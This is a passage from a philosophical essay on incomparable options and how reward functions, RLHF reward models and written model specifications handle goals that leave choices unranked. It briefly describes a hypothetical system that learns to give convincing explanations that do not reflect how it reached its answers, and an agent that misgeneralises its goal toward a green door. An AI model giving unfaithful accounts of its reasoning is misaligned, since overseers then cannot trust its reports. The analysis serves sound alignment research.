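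White uses a proposal by Erik Carlson to work out which plans are reasonable. The agent should plan to stop at the highest setting that she prefers to every lower one. If she can't identify it, she can compare settings that are further apart, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If she prefers 300 to all the earlier settings on this list but finds 350 worse than one of them, she should plan to stop at 300.

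The rule satisfies non-segmentation, because choosing 800 is reasonable if the only alternative is 799, but not if she could have stopped at 300. It also doesn't imply that the person with amnesia, who was never in a position to plan, is irrational. But it makes her choice depend on settings she can no longer return to, which Gustafsson thinks a rational agent should ignore.

White defends this feature with the example of a promise to buy milk. If the nearest shop happened to close early, you wouldn't have to walk to a more distant one. But you would if it closed while you were at the pub, because you caused the inconvenience yourself. The example shows that earlier choices can affect what we owe to other people. It is less clear that they matter in the same way when only the chooser's own money and comfort are at stake.

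### Judging single acts and whole courses of action

These views differ in whether they guide each act or only the course of action as a whole.

| View | A single step | The whole course |
|---|---|---|
| Elson | take it if it adds value; near the peak, it may be vague whether it does | stop in the range where the peak may lie |
| Chappell | weigh its small gains and losses | follows from weighing the steps, as far as they can be compared |
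| Tenenbaum and Raffman | she may refuse it to pursue her project, but no particular refusal is required | achieve each end acceptably |
| Andreou | may be part of something irrational that she is already doing | finish in the best available category |
| White | allowed only if it fits a reasonable plan | follow some reasonable plan |

A constraint on an author's whole course of action rules out reading the newspaper every time she would rather do that than write, but it never implies that she must stop reading now. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think she needs a further rule for when to stop. People who browse the web while they have a memo to write usually stop in time to finish it.

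Budolfson doubts that any existing theory would be much use to a real self-torturer. The self-torturer can try out every setting at the start, but she won't learn from that what it is like to live with the pain for years, or how much the money will mean to her by then. She may not recognise the best range of settings until she has passed most of it and can't go back.

Authors can usually correct their course, but for people who can't rely on themselves to do enough, Tenenbaum recommends *intermediate policies*, such as writing at least 2,000 words a week. This gives the author a definite weekly target, though the end of writing a good book doesn't determine the number. A strict policy is easier to monitor but leaves less room for other ends. An author who finds 2,000 words too few or too many can change the target and still be writing the same book.

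## Can a reward function express a goal that leaves options unranked?

An author can finish a good book without deciding exactly how good it has to be. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward function gives an exact number to everything a system does. In his *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed in 2004 that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

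### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A reward function is *Markov* if each reward depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function can represent a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

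Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. These four alone guarantee a utility function u, and we could define the reward for each step as the amount that step adds to u. But that amount might depend on everything that happened before the step.

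The fifth axiom removes this dependence. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, we get

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

where r(t) is the utility of the step t on its own. Applying this to each step of A in turn gives the familiar sum of discounted rewards.

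Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can encode only goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. Rejecting incomparability follows directly from completeness. Rejecting incommensurability, at least in Chang's sense, takes more than completeness, because people can rank some acts of justice and mercy without a common unit for them. But the axioms together put every history on one scale, which amounts to a common unit. The paper recommends knowing what rewards exclude and being open to other ways of describing goals, but not giving up rewards.

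One odd exception arises under the definition used by Bowling and colleagues, which counts a policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its expected running total is always at least as high. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy's running total alternates forever between 1 and −1 while another's stays at 0. Neither policy is at least as good as the other. If we add 0.5 to the first policy's first reward, its total alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, and the two are still unranked. This pair passes Raz's small-improvement test, but only because the policy with the higher total keeps changing forever. The exception therefore doesn't apply to Sartre's student, whose life is finite.

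### Any of these policies will do

Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on what we take a goal to be. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice must use a Markov reward to convey a task to Bob, a learning agent. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, where she doesn't mind which one Bob follows. A reward expresses the set if every acceptable policy earns a higher expected total than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires all the acceptable policies to earn the same expected total.

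For some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one. One of the paper's examples has two states and two actions, which we can picture as two rooms with a red and a blue button in each. Bob goes back and forth between the rooms whatever he presses, and Alice wants him to use a different colour in each room. Bob's total is the sum of what he earns in each room, so the totals for the two acceptable policies add up to the same amount as the totals for "red in both" and "blue in both". The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

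Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, not to completeness, so it has nothing to do with unranked options. If Bob's observations include the last colour he pressed, Alice can reward him for switching.

Such failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

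In another of their examples, Alice will accept anything except blue in both rooms. No reward can make the three acceptable policies equal and the fourth worse. A reward can put all three above the fourth, but then switching from blue to red must raise Bob's total in each room, so "red in both" earns the most. If Bob maximises his reward, he will always press red, even though Alice had no preference between the three policies.

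Alice could also rank some pairs of policies and leave the others open. Abel and colleagues count a reward as expressing this partial order if it agrees with every comparison Alice made, however it ranks the remaining pairs. A reward could then express the student's goal by ranking leaving-plus above leaving and placing staying anywhere. Bowling and colleagues require the reward to match the preferences exactly, so by their standard no reward can express his goal. So some of the disagreement about whether rewards can express incomplete goals comes from two meanings of "express".

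Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as notation, like the words of a language, and a preference over policies as what the notation means. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward changes the notation but not the preference. They restate the 2021 theorem as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. This is slightly too strong, because in an environment with a single state, Alice can express any set by giving a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others.

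### Permissive goals and vague goals

Abel and Ho point out that a set of acceptable policies divides policies into two classes, good and bad. That is a complete ranking with many ties. If Alice cares only whether Bob's policy is in the set, improving an acceptable policy in some other respect doesn't make it better for her purposes. Raz's test therefore doesn't apply, because it requires an improved option that is better than the original. Her goal is permissive, but it is neither vague nor incomplete.

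Alice may also have written down a set because she couldn't rank its members. Suppose she accepts two routes for a delivery robot, one faster and one quieter, and neither seems better to her. She would prefer the faster route if it saved another minute than if it didn't, but she might still not prefer the improved route to the quieter one. If so, her goal leaves the two original routes unranked, but someone who read only the set would take her to be indifferent between them.

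A permissive goal can have a vague boundary. "Deliver the parcel reasonably soon" might allow anything up to 30 minutes on one sharpening and up to 40 on another. Each sharpening divides all deliveries into good and bad, and a 35-minute delivery is good only on the second. Tenenbaum's vague projects usually seem to be of this kind. A designer who turns such a goal into a reward has to choose a boundary or use a sliding scale on which each extra minute lowers the reward. The sliding scale changes the goal by giving the robot a reason to hurry even when it is already early.

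### Weights, limits and priorities

The simplest way engineers handle goals with more than one objective is a weighted sum, like the score that a self-driving car's planner gives each path. According to Wang, engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much of the research looks for ranges of weights that work reliably in different driving conditions. The weights also distribute risk between road users, because a slightly higher weight on progress means that the car passes a cyclist a little sooner or a little closer. Nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute that risk.

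A designer can instead maximise one objective subject to a limit on another. For example, a taxi company might want as much profit as possible, provided that the expected delay is at most 10 minutes. Plan A brings in £50 with a delay of 10 minutes, and plan B brings in £90 with a delay of 12, so the company prefers A. Plan C has no profit and no delay. A coin flip between A and C has an expected profit of £25 and an expected delay of 5 minutes, while a coin flip between B and C has an expected profit of £45 and an expected delay of 6 minutes. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the option that includes B. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can violate continuity too. But the company can still rank every pair of plans if it treats all plans that break the limit as equally bad.

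A strict priority is also compatible with completeness. If safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, even the smallest chance of a less safe journey outweighs any gain in speed. No gamble between a fast, safe journey and an unsafe one is exactly as good as a slow, safe journey, so continuity fails. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies continuity as the axiom that makes a single number sufficient. A goal can therefore rank every option and still be impossible to represent with a single number.

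This is easy to miss because research on richer kinds of objective often assumes completeness. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including several that use many rewards at once, and find that many can express goals that others can't. But they define an objective as something that ranks every pair of policies. In their versions of multi-objective learning, the designer supplies either a function that combines the total for each reward into one number or a complete ranking of the lists of totals. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) drops completeness to model a person whose utilities compete.

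Planning with an imprecisely known reward looks closer to what a vague goal needs, but it can still produce a complete ranking. In *robust optimisation*, the planner considers a range of possible weights and typically picks the option with the best worst case. This ranks all the options by a single number, their worst-case score. In the earlier weights example, the planner would pick the compromise C over A and B, although C is not best at any weight. If C isn't available, A and B tie, and the slightest improvement to A on both criteria would make the planner choose A.

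Wang objects that robust optimisation assumes there is a correct set of weights that the planner doesn't know, whereas people facing a hard choice may have no correct weights to discover. Wang also contrasts the continuous ranges used in robust optimisation with a collection of separate precise weightings. This difference seems less important, because a vague goal can also have a continuous range of sharpenings. It matters more whether the planner reduces them to a single number.

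### What a Pareto front leaves out

One common method, finding the *Pareto front*, does avoid a complete ranking. The front is the set of options that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. In the liver study, Bertsimas and colleagues compared policies by total deaths, regional differences in access, how far organs travelled, and how ill the recipients were. Their fronts exclude any policy that is worse than another on at least one of these criteria and better on none. The remaining choice is between whole policies rather than individual patients.

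Wang argues that such a front cannot identify the hard choices, just as it could not tell the two fruit shoppers apart. Suppose three policies had these results:

| Policy | Deaths per year | Difference in access between regions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Q | 1,020 | 8.0 |
| R | 1,500 | 7.9 |

All three are on the front, because each policy with more deaths has a smaller difference between regions. But R is clearly worse than Q, since 480 extra deaths are far too many for a tiny gain in equality. The front is also the same whether P and Q are unranked or exactly equal, as they might be for someone who thinks a 2-point reduction in the difference is worth 20 lives. A weighted sum can't leave P and Q unranked either, because it ranks every pair.

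A self-driving car's planner faces the same problem. One path may bring the car slightly closer to a cyclist, and another may force the driver behind to brake. Both can be on the Pareto front, but so can a path that risks a serious collision to save half a second. Once the planner applies its weights, it always finds a best path. A small difference in score may mean that the paths are unranked, or just that one is slightly better.

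Some learning systems give each action a probability, and engineers measure how evenly the probability is spread. We can't use this measure to find the hard choices either. Wang points out that an even spread may come from uncertainty about the facts or from a tie, as well as from options that the goal doesn't rank.

The argument succeeds against the methods Wang describes, but it shows less that optimisation is the wrong kind of process than that these methods lack information. A Pareto front ranks two options only when one is at least as good on every criterion. With two criteria and a weighted sum, this amounts to treating every weight from 0 to 1 as admissible, which leaves half the plane of possible differences between two options unranked. Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave about an eighth unranked. If the designers of a liver policy could agree on a rough range for how many deaths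 a given gain in equality is worth, they could remove R and keep P and Q. Wang's own proposal, an ensemble of models with different weights, relies on a similar idea.

### Is parity a hard limit on machines?

Goodman (2021) draws a much stronger conclusion in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Goodman accepts Chang's view that the options in a hard choice are on a par. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces every result to a single number, and such a function cannot represent parity. Goodman infers that AI cannot resolve hard choices, however much the technology improves, and that we can know this in advance.

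The main example is a program that recommends job candidates and should treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such programs. One requires that 70% of the men and 70% of the women given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Another requires the rates of correct and mistaken recommendations to be the same for men and women. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some of the most natural conditions generally cannot all be met at once. Goodman concludes that certain definitions are on a par, so a person has to commit to one of them before a machine can apply it.

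That doesn't follow from the proof, which shows only that designers have to give something up. They also do so when they reject policy R, and that choice isn't hard. Goodman adds that people have long disagreed about fairness, with respectable arguments on every side, but two people can disagree even if each has a complete ranking. Some definitions of fairness are plausibly unranked for a given employer, though we would need something like the small-improvement test to show it.

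Goodman's argument doesn't depend on parity, because a single number also can't represent options that are incomparable or whose ranking is vague. If epistemicists are right about vagueness, however, a vague ranking has a correct version, and a reward function could represent it even if nobody knew what it was.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from what an objective function can represent to what a machine can do. A machine that always ranks staying above leaving misdescribes the student's values, but it still makes a choice that his values permit. Goodman would reply that the machine hasn't resolved anything, because it hasn't committed itself to the student's mother. But Chang thinks that people may also drift into one of two options on a par without being irrational. Goodman regards drifting as dangerous when the stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt's remarks on people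 who went along with Nazi crimes without conviction. Those people's options, though, were surely not on a par. Arendt's example shows that people shouldn't drift into doing wrong, but it may still be fine to drift into one of two acceptable options.

Wang agrees with Goodman that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, but criticises the argument for several reasons:

- Goodman discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning, and wrote before ChatGPT. A large language model can call a choice hard and explain what favours each option.
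- Neither Goodman nor Chang explains why a machine must recognise hard choices in order to make decisions for people. Ordinary software has made such decisions for decades without doing so.
- Chang defines hard choices by what an agent has reason to do. Wang thinks that no existing AI responds to reasons, so the definition is the wrong place to start.

The second criticism seems the strongest. Goodman needs to show that something goes wrong when a machine picks between unranked options, and whether it does probably depends on who set the machine's weights and who is affected by the result. The third criticism may support Goodman's argument as much as it weakens it, because a machine that can't respond to reasons presumably can't create them by committing itself either.

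The first is less decisive than it looks. Wang thinks a language model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is only playing the part of someone choosing, since it has no wish to see either city. This is harder to say of an agent that then books the flights. But a model that describes a choice as hard may still have learned from a precise objective. Wang notes that developers who train a model to be both accurate and harmless settle the trade-off when they build the reward.

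### Scoring choices instead of outcomes

A designer can use precise rewards to train an agent to choose as if some outcomes were unranked. In the weights example, B is unranked against both A and the improved option A+. The designer can score each choice rather than each outcome, giving 0 if no available option was determinately better than the one chosen, and −1 otherwise.

| Options on offer | Reward |
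|---|---|
| A and B | 0 for either |
| A+ and B | 0 for either |
| A and A+ | −1 for A, 0 for A+ |

An agent that maximises this reward takes A+ over A and may choose either option in the other two cases, as maximality allows. The reward ranks every pair of choices, as Bowling and colleagues' theorem requires. But taking A over B is a different choice from taking A over A+, so ranking the choices doesn't rank the outcomes.

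The designer has to know beforehand which options are determinately better, so this method needs a set of admissible weightings, while an ordinary reward needs only one weighting. Scoring each choice separately also leaves the agent open to the single-souring pump. It gets 0 for swapping A for B and 0 again for swapping B for a slightly worse version of A. To prevent this, the reward must depend on the options the agent has already turned down, and it stays Markov only if the agent's observations include a record of those options.

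The reward also doesn't determine whether the agent takes A or B. An agent that always takes A earns as much reward as one that varies its choice, and always taking A may be hard to distinguish from preferring A.

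## What does a model learn from people who have no ranking to give?

To score choices this way, a designer has to know which options are determinately better. Developers of language models rarely know this for every response a chatbot might write, so they ask people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use the picks to fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a score, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. An annotator who can't rank two responses usually has to pick one anyway.

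### Turning picks into scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of response x, the probability that an annotator picks x over y is

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in score, and notes that a comparison doesn't determine how much the rater valued qualities such as caution or brevity.

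Suppose annotators compare A, B and A+, a slightly improved version of A, seeing each pair equally often. They nearly always pick A+ over A, but they can't rank either against B, so those picks split evenly. The best-fitting scores are about −0.66 for A, 0 for B and 0.66 for A+.

| Pick | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |

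The formula can't match all three rows. If A and B had the same score, A+ would have to beat B as often as it beats A. The best compromise puts B halfway between the other two, which gives the ranking A+, B, A. The annotators never expressed that ranking, and even if each of them had a complete ranking in mind, at most 5% could have that one. B beats A exactly as often as it beats A+, so each person who ranks them A+, B, A must be balanced by someone who ranks them A, B, A+, and only 5% prefer A to A+. The fitted scores also understate how often annotators preferred A+ to A, the one comparison on which they nearly agreed.

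The scores depend on which questions the developers ask. If nobody compares A+ with A, all three options get the same score. If nearly all the questions compare A+ with A, the predicted chance that B beats A rises towards 81%, although the annotators are still split between B and A.

Training then magnifies these differences. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write A or B, the best policy writes B more than 700 times as often as A.

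### A person whose weights vary

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model how a rational person might produce such picks. She has two utility functions and can't compare options when the two disagree. If she has to choose, she combines them with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and draws a new w each time from a distribution with mean t. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which x beats y on the two functions. The paper proves that if w varies only a little, she picks x with a probability of about

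Φ([tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where τ is roughly the standard deviation of w, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and large positive numbers into nearly 100%.

In the weights example, A = (8, 4), B = (4, 8) and A+ = (8.5, 4.5). Suppose t is 0.5 and τ is 0.05. She always picks A+ over A, because it is better on both functions. She picks A over B half the time, and A+ over B about 89% of the time. An observer who assumes that she has a single utility function will conclude that she makes mistakes, mostly when her two functions conflict, even though she never picks an option that is worse on both. In the paper's model, an AI assistant that is certain what she wants would then have no reason to defer to her.

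Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because they force annotators to state a preference. However, their model doesn't quite describe an annotator without a ranking, because it gives her an intended weight, t. Enough picks would reveal t, along with a complete ranking that puts A+ above B. A person with a precise goal who applies it unsteadily could produce the same data. Benavoli and colleagues say that other ways of resolving forced choices have the same effect. The annotators in the three-option example, who split evenly between A and B and also between A+ and B, seem closer to having no ranking.

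One remedy is to let people return both options and to fit several utility functions instead of one. In a simulation, a simulated person with two hidden utility functions made 100 choices among 60 options, each time returning every option that was best on at least one function. A statistical model recovered both functions, apart from changes of scale that don't affect the choices. The simulated person always reported correctly when she couldn't choose, and real annotators may not be that reliable.

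### Lisbon or Barcelona

Suppose someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. Wang points out that this person may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. The choice is the same in all three cases, so an AI system trained on it can't reliably learn what the person values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that preference data record what people chose but not why. The data look the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure.

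The arbitrary pick causes the most trouble. If the person has come to prefer Lisbon, a model that learns this preference correctly predicts what they now want, though it may wrongly predict that others want the same.

Pooling many people's picks creates another ambiguity. An even split between A and B could mean that nobody can rank them, or that half the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that researchers need rankings of three or more responses to do so. Asking the same person twice would also help, since people who pick arbitrarily should sometimes change their answer.

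Wang doubts that adding "incommensurable" to the possible answers would solve the problem on a large scale, because most people don't have the concept and would confuse it with indifference or uncertainty. Experts could make the distinction, but a small group of experts wouldn't represent the public.

Annotators may not need the concept, though, if developers apply Raz's small-improvement test, asking about improved versions of options A and B and allowing the answer "I can't say which is better". People who still can't choose after a noticeable improvement to A might have a single utility function but be unable to notice differences below some threshold. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this from having several utility functions. Improving B as well can rule out the single-threshold explanation. Suppose people notice that A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but can't rank A+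 against B or B+ against A. With a single threshold, the two noticed improvements would make A+ and B+ together worth more than A and B plus twice the threshold, but the two unsettled comparisons would imply that they are worth no more than that. This test takes several times as many questions, and it may be hard to write a response that is better in just one small way.

### What happens to ties

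Many annotation schemes already accept ties, but developers often discard them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset in which 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons remained after ties were dropped. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% between almost evenly matched models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. Dropping ties makes the winner's lead look larger. If 40 people prefer one answer, 30 prefer the other and 30 call it a tie, the lead is 10 percentage points with the ties and about 14 without them.

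Counting each tie as half a vote for each side avoids this exaggeration, but it wouldn't change the three-option example, where the votes are already evenly split. The available labels may also not fit an annotator's judgment. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "Tie", meaning both responses were equally good, or "Both bad / cannot judge". Someone who thinks two responses are good, but neither better than the other nor equally good, has to call them equal or use a label that also covers two bad ones.

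Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested what reward models do with such pairs. They used two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs and recovered the individual judgements that the published versions had merged. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Most disagreements came from things such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt, not mistakes.

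The researchers trained Bradley–Terry models on the majority's label for each pair. On new pairs from the first dataset, the response the model scored higher got an average 79% probability of winning where annotators agreed on a winner, and 66% where most had called a tie. (These figures match the three-option example by coincidence.) Training on every annotator's label lowered the averages to 67% and 58%. Skywork, a much larger published reward model, gave 84% and 76%. The higher-scored response always gets at least 50%, so even a model that barely separated the two responses would average slightly above 50% on ties, but Skywork's 76% is a firm preference.

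Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. Their version was considerably better at telling disputed pairs of responses from agreed ones. But the distribution describes how much users vary, so a pair for which nobody has a ranking may look the same as one that people rank in opposite ways.

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and they also have trouble with unranked options. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models someone's ranking of single items and asks about bundles that the ranking doesn't settle. For example, one bundle might contain the best and worst items, while the other contains two items from the middle. The correct answer is "can't decide", but some models applied a rule they hadn't been given, without saying so, and chose the bundle with the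 highest-ranked item. When models could no longer express uncertainty, almost all the uncertain answers became "yes" instead of dividing evenly between "yes" and "no". The even split in the three-option example may therefore be optimistic. If annotators who can't decide tend to answer the same way, the reward model will learn that tendency as a preference.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The researchers dropped these answers and ranked the values using the rest. For one model, Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with the ranking implied by its forced choices in the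 dilemmas. The correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value in the abstract questions too.

Forcing the models to choose had apparently hidden some stable priorities. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many declined so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A neutral answer doesn't show that two values are unranked, since a model may answer "Depends" only because the question lacks detail.

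### Targets written in words

Some developers describe the target in words instead of relying only on comparisons. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* that describes in detail how its models should behave. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises, revises and compares responses using a list of principles called a constitution. Edelman and colleagues object that such documents depend on how the model interprets them, and that developers have to keep patching them when vague principles fail in new situations.

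In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these failures systematically. They took 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and used language models to write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests.

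They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models judged the responses by majority vote, and one of the judges, o3, was also among the five being checked. Where the five gave similar responses, all five failed together 0.7% of the time. Where they differed most, all five failed together 9.7% of the time. This is some evidence of a problem in the Spec itself, because such varied responses should have included an acceptable one if the Spec allowed any. The judges also disagreed often. Each pair reached the same verdict about 70% of the time, and overall agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

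Some failures occurred because two instructions conflicted, such as assuming that the user has good intentions and avoiding harm. Others occurred because a term was vague, such as "objective point of view". When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and it isn't clear which of them, if either, took that point of view.

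A third case shows that a specification can fail to rank responses that most people would rank. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges found every response compliant with the Spec, although the more helpful ones were plainly better.

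### Who supplies the missing precision?

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges, who must use their discretion when laws conflict or don't settle a case. They applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to two public datasets in which people compared pairs of responses, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They used GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a response, or all those that did favoured the same one.

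Annotators also used their discretion where the principles seemed to leave them none. When the principles gave a unanimous verdict, annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Some of these disagreements may come from errors by GPT-4o, and neither group of annotators was working from these 21 principles.

Wang objects that principles can conflict over options that are easy to rank, as a fruit shopper's two criteria can. The study therefore measures how often a list of principles fails to settle a choice, whether the choice is hard or easy.

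To find out who provides this help, Buyl and colleagues estimated how each annotator ranked the principles when they conflicted. They used a formula like Bradley and Terry's, which gave every annotator a complete ranking whether or not the annotator had one. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. The chatbots trained with those reward models ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently, slightly more than the 69% and 39% before training. The researchers measured this by asking the chatbots to judge responses, so the chatbots' own writing might follow the human priorities more closely. Still, the result suggests that the reward models learned the annotators' way of settling conflicts, but training did not pass it on to the chatbots.

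Developers also influence the outcome by choosing the annotators and their instructions. Anthropic has said it largely let its crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, while OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers. In Anthropic's published account of Constitutional AI, the model draws one principle for each comparison of two responses. If two principles conflict, the one drawn more often decides more of the comparisons. Adding a second version of a principle to the list would therefore give it more weight, even if nobody intended that.

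The companies' models also tend to fill the gaps with different priorities. In the stress test by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favor efficiency. Such a pattern may or may not amount to a goal of the model's own.

### Do plural values defeat any fixed specification?

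In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed specification of human values can keep a powerful AI system aligned, partly because those values are plural. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. Designers have to invent one to write a reward function, and a constitution that requires both helpfulness and harmlessness states the conflict without resolving it. Keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act. In Spizzirri's view, it can then weigh the objectives implicitly, which brings back the common measure; choose arbitrarily, which gives up the claim to be aligned; or ask a person, which can't be done for every decision.

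Options can sometimes be ranked even when the values they involve have no common unit, which this argument overlooks. A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, uses Chang's distinction to make this point. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common unit, but refusing to explain how to build a bomb is still better for humanity than explaining it. The post recommends asking annotators which response is better in one stated respect, such as benefiting humanity, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately. That would make the question clearer, but some pairs would remain unranked, and annotators who had to choose between them would still produce misleading data.

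The reply to Goodman also applies where options really are unranked. The person's values can still permit an arbitrary pick, provided that a series of such picks doesn't lead to a worse outcome. A fixed specification could state which comparisons are settled and leave the others open. Plural values still count against a specification that claims to rank everything correctly or hides whose interests an arbitrary choice favours.

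Spizzirri argues that the problem arises only when a specification stops responding to the process it governs, and proposes instead a system whose values keep developing through interaction with people. But if that system's values leave A and B unranked when it has to act, it has the same three ways of choosing as a system with a fixed specification.

A better argument for revision is that the meaning of a specification can become unclear as the world changes. Spizzirri gives the example of a system trained to be transparent, when that meant explaining its reasoning clearly. It later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful. Both were admissible sharpenings from the start, but they hardly ever conflicted while clear explanations were also faithful. This would be a problem even if transparency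 were the only value in the specification. Developers can amend the wording once the two meanings conflict, but they may have had no reason to distinguish them earlier.

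## Does an agent trained on an underspecified target have a determinate goal?

If a system's training never separated clear explanations from faithful ones, its designers may not know which of the two it now aims at. There may also be no fact about which one it aims at. We need to distinguish what the designers want, what the training signal rewards, and what the trained agent pursues, because any of these can be precise when the others are not.

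### The coin and the green door

Suppose designers train an agent to find a coin in a maze, and also want it to pick up gems that aren't too far off its route. They turn this vague wish into an exact reward signal of 1 for the coin, which ends the episode, 0.2 for each gem, and −0.01 for each step. An agent that learns to maximise this signal will fetch a gem that adds 19 steps to its route and leave one that adds 21, so it has a limit of 20 steps that the designers never had in mind.

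Now suppose that the coin lies beside a green door in every training maze. An agent that heads for green doors then gets the same reward as one that heads for coins. The reward signal is not vague, since the reward is given for reaching coins, not doors. But the two are never apart in training, so the signal leaves open which goal the agent learns.

The agent's goal may also be imprecise. Suppose the designers then build mazes where the coin and the door are apart. The agent goes to the coin if it is at most 3 steps farther away than the door, and to the door if the coin is more than 7 steps farther. At every distance in between, it goes to the coin about half the time, depending on things like the colour of the walls.

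### Rewards that fit the same conduct

It is also hard to infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour, because many functions fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes, it is consistent with whatever a system does.

Other changes to a reward function preserve the best behaviour without making every policy optimal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Give each position s in the maze any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

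R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

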